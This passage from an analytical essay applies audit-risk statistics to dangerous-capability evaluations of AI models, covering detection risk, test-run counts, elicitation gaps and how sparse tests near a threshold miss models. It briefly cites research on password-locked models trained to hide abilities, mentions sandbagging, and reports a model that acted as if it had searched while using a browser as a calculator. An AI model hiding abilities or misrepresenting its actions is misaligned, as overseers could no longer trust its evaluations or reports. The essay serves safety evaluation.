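The posterior depends on the prior, r, and a developer could choose a low value to justify a release. Leslie answered that auditors who fudge their priors to save work know that they lack the assurance they set out to obtain. That is weak protection when a company is judging its own product. Publishing the posterior for a range of values of r would be more useful, because readers could see whether the case for release depends on an optimistic value.

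### Models close to the threshold

So far the calculations have allowed for only two kinds of account, one with no error and one with an error just large enough to be material. Leslie pointed out that errors come in all sizes, and recalculated the posterior to allow for this. In these examples an error rate of 3 percent is material, and the auditor examines 115 items and finds no errors. If the accounts are equally likely to have no errors or an error rate just above 3 percent, the posterior risk is 2.9 percent. If they are equally likely to have an error rate just below or just above 3 percent, the posterior risk is almost 50 percent, because a clean sample is about equally unlikely at both rates.

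Leslie called that second prior unrealistic and also tried more plausible ones. One gave a 75 percent chance of a material error, with the possible error rates spread around a peak at the threshold. The posterior was 24.6 percent, compared with 8.3 percent in the two-point version. With a 25 percent chance of a material error and a similar peak, the posterior was 4.3 percent instead of 1 percent. Moving that peak down to half the material rate reduced the posterior to 1.7 percent. The posterior therefore depends on how the prior spreads probability across error rates, as well as on the total probability it gives to a material error.

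Abilities also come in degrees, and a developer often has reason to expect a new model to land near a threshold, for example because its predecessor fell just short. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 650 are safe and 350 are hazardous. The evaluation passes 96 percent of models well below the threshold and 4 percent of models well above it. If every model is either well below or well above the threshold, 638 pass, and 14 of those, or about 2 percent, are hazardous.

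Now suppose that 400 models are well below the threshold, 250 just below, 250 just above and 100 well above. The evaluation passes 56 percent of those just below and 44 percent of those just above. As before, 638 models pass, but 114 of them, or 18 percent, are hazardous. Neither r nor the overall pass rate has changed.

DR has changed, from 4 percent in the first group of models to 33 percent in the second. An evaluator who measured DR by planting strong, obvious abilities would get the lower figure and could wrongly apply it to models near the line. DR has to be an average over the hazardous models that the developer can realistically expect. Derks and colleagues show how high DR can be near a limit. In their example, an auditor allows 3 percent of purchase orders to be wrong and checks a sample of 99, using a conventional statistical test that keeps false alarms below 5 percent. If 4 percent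 of the orders in the population are wrong, the auditor would fail to reject it about 90 percent of the time.

Woodhead, Dixon and Skerratt (2001) went further in *The impact of false rejection risk on posterior audit risk measurement*, arguing that testing leaves the posterior risk unchanged unless the chance of rejecting the accounts jumps at the material error. Without such a jump, they held, inherent and control risk alone would determine the posterior. This is true of accounts whose errors lie immediately on either side of the material error, but testing can still help when some of the possible errors lie further away. In Leslie's spread-out example, a clean sample reduced the risk from 75 to 24.6 percent.

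Woodhead and colleagues also concluded that careful planning produces the necessary jump, and that planned and posterior risk then differ very little. The simple formula supports this when r is low. When r is high, the two risks differ noticeably even for a test that in theory separates safe from hazardous models well, as the one-in-three figure above shows.

Developers can reduce the problem by setting the pass mark below the threshold, as Google DeepMind does with its alert thresholds. Suppose a stricter mark passes 90 percent of the models well below the threshold, 20 percent of those just below, 10 percent of those just above, and none of those well above. Then 435 models pass, of which 25, or 6 percent, are hazardous. But the evaluation also flags 240 safe models instead of 126, and each of those gets further testing or safeguards it doesn't need.

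A hazard just above the threshold may also do less harm than one far above it, but both count equally in a posterior probability. In the example with the original pass mark, 110 of the 114 missed hazards lie just above the threshold. That might reassure a developer who set the threshold cautiously, but it is less reassuring if the threshold marks the point at which the risk becomes intolerable.

Kinney doubted that using a full range of error sizes would greatly change the relative sample sizes the formulas recommend, because earlier studies had found no meaningful differences and auditors' judgments are imprecise anyway. This argument is about how much to test, so it does not make a clean result more informative when safe and hazardous models score alike.

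### The defence that the formula is only for planning

Defenders of the joint formula can reply that it was never meant to give the probability of an error after a clean audit. The appendix to PCAOB's *AU Section 350 Audit Sampling* offers it only as a planning aid. Before an audit begins, nobody knows whether it will find anything, so a joint probability is a reasonable quantity to plan with. *Audit Risk Modelling* (Woodhead, 1992) describes two traditions, a multiplicative model of planned risk in the United States and Britain and a Bayesian model of posterior risk in Canada.

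Leslie answered that auditors should plan with a model consistent with the one they will use to evaluate the evidence. An auditor gives an opinion on a particular set of accounts and needs the risk that those accounts are wrong to be low. Under the American approach, an auditor who found no material error assumed the audit had met its objective and never calculated the risk that remained. The auditing standards of the time partly support Leslie, since the PCAOB's AU Section 312 told auditors to consider audit risk both when choosing their procedures and "in evaluating the results of those procedures".

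Leslie also did not accept that errors in the formula would average out. A model that ignores inherent risk leads auditors to do too much work on sound accounts and too little on bad ones, and the extra work on a good company does not help people who lose money on a bad one. Similarly, a low joint risk across all of an AI developer's models is little help to the public if the one model that approaches a dangerous threshold has a posterior risk of 64 percent.

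Kinney thought the danger was smaller in practice than Leslie did, because an auditor who strongly expected an error would probably not use the formula to test for one. The auditor would instead try to estimate the size of the error so that the company could correct it. When r is high, an AI developer could likewise assume that the model has the ability without waiting for an evaluation to prove it, then measure how far the ability extends and build safeguards to match.

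If the developer does test, Leslie's advice for audits where errors are thought likely beforehand applies. Auditors commonly began with a small sample and enlarged it only if they found errors. Leslie proposed that an auditor who expected an error but found none should search further, because the result contradicted the expectation. If general benchmarks suggest that a model is over the threshold, a clean result would be a reason to keep testing.

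## What can the number of test runs establish?

Evaluators often run a test many times and report that the model never succeeded. The number of runs affects DR because a model that succeeds only occasionally can fail every run by chance. Auditors face the same problem when they check a sample of records and find no errors. A short calculation shows how much either result can prove.

### The bound from a clean record

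Let p be the model's true success rate, the share of all relevant attempts in which it would succeed, and let n be the number of runs. If the runs are independent, the model fails all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest success rate that a clean record leaves plausible, evaluators usually look for the rate at which a clean record would occur 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

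If evaluators see no dangerous behavior in n independent runs, they can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate above the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms simplifies this bound. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur credits the formal version to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1 percent. After ten, the rule of three gives 30 percent, while the exact formula gives 26 percent.

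AU Section 350, a PCAOB auditing standard, gives the example of an auditor who will rely on a control if staff fail to follow it in no more than 5 percent of cases. If a sample of 60 cases contains no failures, the auditor may conclude that the risk of the true rate being above 5 percent is acceptably low. The standard does not show the arithmetic, but a control with a 5 percent failure rate would produce a sample with no failures 4.6 percent of the time (0.95^60 = 0.046). If the sample contains two failures, the auditor may conclude that the risk is unacceptably high. At a true rate of 5 percent, a sample of 60 would contain two or fewer failures 42 percent of the time.

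The 4.6 percent would be the sampling part of DR only for an AI model that succeeds in exactly 5 percent of attempts. The same 60 runs would miss 55 percent of models with a success rate of 1 percent, and 0.2 percent of models with a success rate of 10 percent. A developer therefore has to express the threshold as a success rate before choosing the number of runs. If a model counts as hazardous when it succeeds in at least 1 percent of attempts, 299 independent clean runs bring the chance of missing it below 5 percent. The posterior risk differs from this chance because it also depends on r.

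The error bars that AI researchers usually report fail when a model never succeeds. The usual formula for the standard error is the square root of p̂(1 − p̂)/n, where p̂ is the observed success rate and n is the number of test runs. With no successes, the standard error is zero and the result looks certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested 95 percent intervals based on this formula on 80,000 simulated sets of results, with between 3 and 100 questions each. Even with 100 questions, the intervals contained the true success rate only 92.5 percent of the time.

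Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian calculation. If an evaluator initially treats all success rates as equally likely, the Bayesian upper bound after 60 clean runs is 4.8 percent. The zero-event formula gives 4.9 percent, so choosing between it and the Bayesian calculation matters little when the runs are independent and all clean.

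### Repeated attempts at the same task

Evaluators may reach 300 runs by giving a model ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, but these runs are not independent. If the model lacks the skill for a task, evaluators learn little from the nine failures after the first.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per task. The correlation ρ measures how similar the results of attempts at the same task are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If m is 10 and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the 300 runs provide about as much information as 55 independent ones. The rule of three then gives a bound of 5.5 percent instead of 1 percent.

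| Correlation (ρ) | Design effect | Effective runs out of 300 | Approximate bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.04 | 1.4 | 221 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 0.74 | 7.7 | 39 | 7.7% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 30 | 10.0% |

To see why the correction is so large, suppose a model succeeds half the time on one task in ten and never on the others, so that its overall success rate is 5 percent and ρ is close to 0.5. Ten attempts would almost certainly reveal a success on any task the model can do, but a random set of 30 tasks has a 4 percent chance of including no such task. A model with the same overall success rate would have about a one in five million chance of failing all 300 runs if they were independent.

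The effective sample size is only an approximation for clean records, because statisticians derived the design effect for the spread of an average. The exact bound depends on how success rates vary between tasks. If they follow a beta distribution, a common model for rates, the bound with ρ at 0.5 is about 3.4 percent, which is still more than three times the figure for independent runs.

Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of correction for language model tests in which several questions share a passage of text. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, cites Miller for the finding that corrected standard errors can be more than three times the uncorrected ones. If the standard error is three times as large, the test is only as precise as one with a ninth as many runs, all independent.

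*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked the design effect against real results. A small mathematics model answered school problems that came in many variants of the same templates. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The correlation between variants, estimated from other questions, was 0.74. The simple formula predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 2.8, but on held-out questions it grew by a factor of 3.5. A fuller formula, which allowed for the limited supply of templates, predicted the increase almost exactly.

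The correlation was only about 0.04 for coding tasks from the same software project, so evaluators cannot assume one value for every test. Results from repeated attempts at the same task may also be more alike than results on the related problems Qiu studied.

The correlation can't be estimated from a clean record, because every result is the same. Evaluators have to estimate it from other data, such as results on easier tasks or from earlier models. Qiu's coding results suggest that this can work. When all 40 tasks came from one project, intervals calculated by resampling whole projects within the test never contained the true score. Intervals widened using a correlation from earlier models' results contained it about 95 percent of the time.

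Published results of zero successes are hard to compare because developers count different things. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), OpenAI counted repeated attempts at a single task in one result, while Anthropic counted tasks in another and allowed 30 attempts at each. In a Gemini report, a challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the challenge. These examples do not show how common each practice is. Thirty failures at one task do not rule out a success rate of up to 9.5 percent on that task, and they set no limit on the success rate for other tasks.

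The bound also changes when a dangerous task has several steps. Evaluators sometimes divide such a task into milestones and start the model from a prepared position at each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what evaluators can conclude when the model fails every time. In its example, a model fails all ten tries at each of four milestones, and the evaluator wants 97.5 percent confidence that the model has at most a 1 percent chance of completing the whole task. If every failure sends the model back to the start, the evaluator can draw this conclusion for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the model keeps its progress after a failure, the limit is 10 attempts.

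The difference arises because the record is consistent with a success rate of about 9 percent at each milestone. At that rate, four successes in a row are very unlikely, but four successes spread over a longer effort are not. Both figures also assume that the model would do no better at a milestone in real use than from the prepared position. The test does not check this assumption.

### Rare successes at deployment scale

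A 1 percent bound on the success rate is weak protection if users make a million attempts, because 10,000 attempts could still succeed. Under the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million independent runs with no successes. No developer could run a test that many times if each run needs human novices in a laboratory or hours of work by an AI agent.

Rare successes matter most when users can retry easily and can tell one success from hundreds of failures, as they might when trying to break into a computer system. If the true rate equals the bound, a user who makes as many independent attempts as the evaluators did has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

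Kaur's calculations suggest where larger tests stop being useful. Suppose evaluators want a clean result to at least halve the odds that a model has a given harm rate rather than half that rate. With 100,000 independent trials, this is possible only for harm rates above about 14 in a million. For rarer harms, Kaur argues, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of building bigger benchmarks.

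Researchers have tried to address the problem by predicting rare behaviour from small tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful answer, instead of recording only whether it did. A prompt that doesn't produce one on the first try may still do so one time in a thousand. They took the ten highest probabilities in a test set, fitted a line to them on a transformed scale, and extended the line to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

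In one experiment, researchers generated prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability of a dangerous answer to any single prompt in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some predictions were much further off. About a third of the predictions were too low, which is the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

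The method gives developers far more information than a count of failures, but it assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their approach. The method also needs probabilities above zero. For a particular sentence or keyword, they could often get these from the model's internal probabilities, but if every run of a long agent task fails, there is no trend to extrapolate.

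In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate the probability that a single prompt produces a harmful answer. They altered a model to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original model directly. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. An outside evaluator would need access to the model's weights to do the same.

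Their results also show that sampling one answer per prompt can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when asked once. Over 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For one request to Phi-4, another small model, the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 percent. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be badly wrong for another.

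Other researchers have extended these methods to lower rates. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates testing on inputs where failures are likely and corrects the estimate for that choice. It reports relative standard errors of about 1 percent for failure rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses probabilities as low as one in a billion, where direct sampling is impractical.

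Finding realistic examples of rare behaviour remains difficult. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared methods for finding them, using behaviours simple enough to define as text patterns. None was both efficient and faithful to how the model would produce the behaviour.

Much of this research measures how often a model misbehaves or fails to refuse, while a dangerous capability evaluation is meant to find the most a model can do. A very low rate of harmful answers may mean only that the model usually refuses, which is evidence about CR. These methods can improve an estimate of DR when the rare event is the model succeeding at the dangerous task.

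### Which uses the tests represent

A bound on a success rate applies to the population from which the evaluator drew the runs. Auditors usually know what population they are sampling. The PCAOB says every item in it should have a chance of being selected, and an auditor can number a company's invoices and pick some at random. But no evaluator has a list of all the harmful uses of an AI model. Evaluators instead write tasks themselves, choose the most worrying ones, or reuse published tasks.

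Auditing guidance treats a deliberate selection differently from a sample. In an example from the AICPA's 1992 guide to audit sampling, a company has bought five large assets for $1.6 million and 400 smaller ones for $400,000. The auditor may examine all five large purchases because they matter most, but cannot project the results to the 400 smaller ones. Similarly, if evaluators choose 60 tasks because they look especially dangerous, the 5 percent bound does not automatically apply to the thousands of tasks they left out.

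Deliberately selected tests can still give strong evidence. If every practical route to a weapon requires a particular step, a model that cannot help with that step is less dangerous, even if the evaluators never tested the other steps. But this conclusion depends on whether experts are right that the step is necessary, and more test runs add no support for that judgment.

Evaluators can also create an artificial population of prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) generated prompts from a mathematical distribution and estimated how often models produced extremely long or repetitive answers. It split each small probability into a product of larger conditional ones, using the same chain rule as the audit formula. The estimates varied considerably with the distribution of prompts, so the paper presents them as a basis for comparing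 models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

OpenAI has come closer to a random sample of real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and an earlier model, removed the final answer, and had a new model write its own. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time.

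This approach works best for common behaviour in ordinary conversations. According to the paper, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The zero-event formula puts the chance of missing it at about 90 percent. The main study also excluded business customers and developers who reach the model through OpenAI's programming interface. If a new model has an ability that its predecessor lacked, old conversations may contain few attempts to use it.

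### Sampling and nonsampling risk

More test runs reduce sampling risk, which comes from testing only some of the possible cases, but not nonsampling risk, which comes from everything else. The PCAOB gives the example of an auditor who asks a company's customers to confirm the debts it has recorded for them. This cannot reveal debts the company never recorded, no matter how many customers reply. An auditor may also examine the right document and miss an error in it.

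AI evaluators can make similar mistakes. They may choose unsuitable tasks, or a grader may mark a dangerous answer as harmless. Poor prompting can leave an elicitation gap, and the model may sandbag. Running the same test again repeats these faults. Kaur similarly separates sample size from the other requirements for relying on a test. The test needs enough data, but its inputs must also represent real use, and its results must hold beyond the particular items tested.

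The OpenAI study contains an example of a large nonsampling error. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information ("calculator hacking") 1.7 times in 100,000 conversations. The actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attributed most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. Running more conversations through the same simulation would have made the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

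The two risks combine in a simple way. Let w be the chance that a test would miss a hazard however many times evaluators ran it, and let s be the chance that an otherwise sound test misses it through sampling. Then:

DR = w + (1 − w) × s

The table shows DR for a model that succeeds in 1 percent of attempts, assuming independent runs:

| Nonsampling risk (w) | DR after 299 runs | DR after 459 runs | DR with unlimited runs |
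|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| 5% | 10% | 6% | 5% |
| 20% | 24% | 21% | 20% |

Auditors who use the formula in AU Section 350 work in the top row, because the section's appendix assumes that quality controls make nonsampling risk negligible. The current standard, the PCAOB's AS 2315, makes the same assumption. This is reasonable when procedures are well established. For example, an auditor can compare an invoice with a contract and a delivery record, and a supervisor can repeat the check.

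AI evaluators have much less reason to set w at zero. When a model fails a task, the run shows what it did with particular instructions and tools, but there is no separate record of what it could have done. Quality control can catch a broken test or a careless grader, but it cannot rule out that someone will later find a better way to draw out the ability.

The formula IR × CR × DR is valid for any value of w, because DR covers every way of missing a hazard. But auditors also use the formula to turn a target for detection risk into a sample size, and that works only if w is negligible or the evaluator can estimate it separately. With a prior hazard probability of 0.6, for example, a developer needs a DR of 3.5 percent to reduce the posterior risk to 5 percent, and no number of runs can achieve that if w is 5 percent.

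## How much ability do evaluators fail to draw out?

A model that isn't deliberately underperforming can still fail a dangerous task in testing and then succeed when a user gives it better tools. This elicitation gap is a source of nonsampling risk, but evaluators can measure part of it by retesting the same model with better methods and seeing how much its score rises.

### Where the gap comes from

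Evaluators can often raise a model's score, sometimes by a lot, by rewording the prompt or giving the model better agent software, the program that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. In a 2024 test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 percent of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* recounts that the same model exploited 71 percent at the first attempt when researchers gave it new agent software, and 100 percent when they allowed several attempts.

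Evaluators also miss ability when they limit computing costs by capping the tokens (fragments of text) that a model can read and write during a task. A model that reaches the cap fails, even if it was close to succeeding.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) can bring out abilities that prompts do not. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) trained models to hide certain abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the abilities without it. A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to recover them fully. Training on one hidden ability could also recover others that had a different password. But fine-tuning may be unreliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, for example because the model is better at the task than any human.

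Users may also have help from a specialist, who can see where a model went wrong and tell it what to try next. The cybersecurity benchmark *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much such advice helps. After a failed run, agents received targeted feedback and a summary of what they had done, then started again. This raised success rates by 5 to 7 percentage points.

Elicitation methods improve after a model is released. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a developer probably cannot match everything the machine learning community will later invent. If the model stays on the developer's own servers, the developer can repeat the evaluation as methods improve and restrict access if the results become worrying. If the developer has published the weights, it can still repeat the evaluation, but it cannot take the model back.

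### Measurements from 2026

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, have measured how much a larger budget adds. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They let the models submit answers repeatedly and compared performance at the budgets evaluators usually allow with performance at larger ones:

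| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Software | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

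The software gains are small partly because evaluators already allow large budgets for those tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25 percent. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added almost nothing. An evaluator therefore cannot apply the gap from one subject to another.

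Repeated submissions also raised scores, by between 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct, which suits some dangers better than others. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when it did not. Someone breaking into a computer finds out at once whether an attack has worked, but someone growing a virus may wait days to find out, so the lower figure is probably the better guide for viruses.

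The evidence for a large gap is strongest in cybersecurity. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the company Irregular, models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern, with no plateau, in simulated attacks on a corporate network and an industrial control system.

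Ordinary attackers can afford these budgets. At the limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost AISI about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. An attacker may need to succeed only once, whereas evaluators have to pay for repeated runs on many tasks to estimate a success rate.

AISI also expresses the gap in terms of time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the estimated horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so an evaluator who keeps the budget fixed may miss more with each release. DR would then rise along with the prior hazard probability, r.

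A larger budget does not always help much. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a substantially larger token budget made a negligible difference for one model on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, even though the model had reached its token limit in about 81 percent of its failures. In *CyberGym-E2E*, extending the time limit from 30 to 60 minutes helped substantially, and a further extension to 90 minutes helped less. Evaluators have to measure the effect of a larger budget, because they cannot infer it from the number of runs that hit the limit.

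### When a failed test puts a limit on risk

Success on a test task proves that a model can do at least that much. To use a failure as evidence of safety, evaluators need an upper bound, a level of performance that the model will not exceed in real use. Redwood Research divides the work of finding this bound into four steps: choosing a measure of risk, building a test task that resembles the dangerous one, drawing out the model's best performance on it, and extrapolating from that performance to the risk.

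When the danger is human misuse, evaluators can get an upper bound on what attackers could do with a model by standing in for them. The bound holds if the evaluators are at least as good at using the model as the attackers they represent. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and are individually more skilled, and they can read the same published research. Outsiders can check this comparison of labour and skill. It holds only for the type of attacker being represented, since the same contractors would be a poor substitute for an intelligence service.

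The bound is harder to establish when the model itself might cause the harm, because no human attacker sets the standard. Evaluators then need to know what the model could do if something in real use unlocked an ability that never appeared in testing. An honest model can hold back in several ways. It may retain an aversion to harmful tasks, or imitate how a person would do the task when it has a better method of its own. Evaluators can remove much of the aversion by testing a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to comply with every request. (A model might also underperform deliberately, which is a separate problem.)

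Imitation is harder to correct, because fine-tuning on human demonstrations can make it worse. Redwood Research notes that AI agents in one set of research tasks checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. Training such an agent to work like a person might lower its performance. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, avoids this problem only if evaluators can recognise good results and the training finds the strategies that produce them.

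Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out the assumptions that a developer makes when it treats a failed test as evidence of safety. They think that all three in this table could perhaps be justified for misuse, but are much more doubtful about harm by the model itself:

| Assumption | What has to be true | Misuse by people | Harm by the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat coverage | Evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm | They must find every route that attackers could find | The model may notice routes that people do not |
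| Proxy validity | A model that fails the test task cannot do the dangerous one | They must understand the threat as well as attackers do | The model may succeed by an inhuman method that does not need the tested skill |
| Adequate elicitation | Evaluators have drawn out the ability | They need better access to the model than attackers have | They must get close to the model's true limit |

Adequate elicitation is the easiest of these assumptions to check by experiment, at least for misuse. A second team can try stronger methods, and any rise in the score shows that the first evaluation missed some ability. Proxy validity is easier to refute than to confirm. It fails if anyone completes the dangerous task without the tested skill, but evaluators usually cannot run that task to look for such cases. There is no test of whether threat coverage is complete. Outside experts can suggest routes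 that the developer overlooked, and it is somewhat reassuring if several of them independently find nothing new.

In a later paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on ability, because there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has been good enough. Redwood Research wants a narrower bound, on what particular actors will achieve in a particular deployment, so the two positions need not conflict. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess misuse if they outperformed the attackers, but think it extremely likely that current evaluations fall short of that standard. The narrower bound is enough for the audit formula, provided that the definition of the hazard names the same actors and deployment.

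The nonsampling part of DR, w, depends on all three assumptions. Suppose, to invent an example, that there is a 95 percent chance that evaluators have considered the relevant route to harm. If they have, there is a 90 percent chance that the test task is a valid proxy, and if it is, an 85 percent chance that they draw out the ability. The chance that all three assumptions hold is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85, or 73 percent. If the evaluation misses the hazard whenever an assumption fails, w is 27 percent. Perfect elicitation would reduce w only to about 15 percent.

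### When tests run out near the threshold

Evaluators can also underestimate a model because they have too few tests at the level it has reached. Bova and colleagues model this by placing danger on a single scale from 0 to 10. Their estimate of a model's danger is the highest level at which any test reveals it. Let k be the rate at which tests detect danger at each level, and d the distance by which a model exceeds the threshold. If k is constant, then:

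Chance of missing the crossing = exp(−k × d)

The estimate is also below the true level by about 1/k on average. When k is 0.5, it is about two units too low, and the tests miss 61 percent of models that are one unit over the threshold. When k is 2, it is about half a unit too low, and the tests miss 14 percent of these models.

In their simulations, the threshold is at level 5 and models become more dangerous by one unit per time step. Bova and colleagues compare a strong set of tests with one whose detection rate is a quarter as high. They then let the detection rate drop to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if evaluators ran out of money to build harder tests:

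| Testing | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay if detected (time steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | Close to 0 | 0.5 |
| Weak at every level | Just under 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Strong up to level 6, then very weak | About 0.1 | Just under 0.5 |
| Weak up to level 6, then very weak | 0.4 | 1.27 |

Weak tests do fairly well if they continue far above the threshold, because a later test will probably catch a model that an earlier one missed. Without those later tests, the chance of missing the crossing rises from about 0.1 to 0.4. The average delay falls, but only because it excludes undetected crossings. If the threshold lies above the level where testing becomes sparse, even the strong programme misses more than 80 percent of crossings.

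These numbers are illustrations. Bova and colleagues did not estimate k for any real evaluation, and they doubt that a single scale of danger or a constant detection rate would hold in practice. The simulations still show that it would be a mistake for developers to build tests only up to a threshold.

Some real test suites are already too easy to measure the limits of the latest models. The longest task in AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks would take a person 12 hours. AISI found that two models from 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded on the longest tasks nearly every time, even with only 2.5 million tokens. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in January that its suite had relatively few tasks left that the latest models could not do. A near-perfect score on such a suite shows that a model has crossed the threshold if the threshold lies within the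 suite's range of difficulty, but not if it lies beyond the hardest task.

METR has since added harder tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), these include much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one judgment task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reported that these capabilities were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

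Such low scores might reflect a real weakness, but they are weaker evidence of inability than low scores on coding tasks. Evaluators can train a model on coding tasks until its score stops rising, because a computer can check whether a program works. They cannot easily do this with research plans, which nobody can score quickly and reliably. The elicitation gap may therefore be hardest to measure for the kind of judgment a model would need to automate AI research.

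### From a gap to a detection risk

To see how the gap enters the formula, suppose a test is scored from 0 to 100 with a threshold of 50, and a model scores 35. From experience, the evaluators believe that the gap between measured and full ability follows a normal distribution with a mean of 8 points and a standard deviation of 7. The model's full ability is over the threshold if the gap is more than 15 points, which is one standard deviation above the mean. The chance of that is about 16 percent.

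This distribution gives a 13 percent chance of a negative gap, although a gap in the strict sense cannot be negative. Negative values can represent lucky runs or a test that is easier than the real task. If the evaluators rule out negative gaps, the 16 percent rises to 18 percent.

The 16 percent is a posterior risk, meaning the probability that the model is over the threshold given its score, so multiplying it by IR and CR as if it were DR would be a mistake. The calculation also assumes that every level of ability was equally plausible before the test. If general benchmarks had instead led the evaluators to expect an ability of about 55, with a standard deviation of 10, the probability would be 30 percent. If they had expected about 35, it would be 5 percent.

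DR, by contrast, is the probability that a model scores low enough to pass, given that it is hazardous. If evaluators pass any model that scores below 50, they miss a model with a true ability of 60 whenever its score falls more than 10 points short of its ability, which happens 39 percent of the time. They miss 87 percent of models exactly at the threshold. Because scores fall short by an average of 8 points, a pass mark equal to the threshold catches few of the hazardous models just above it.

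### How large a safety margin should be

The usual remedy is a safety margin between the pass mark and the threshold, like the one that Google DeepMind's alert thresholds provide. With the same invented gap, the table shows how often evaluators would miss a hazardous model, and how often they would flag a safe model with a true ability of 40:

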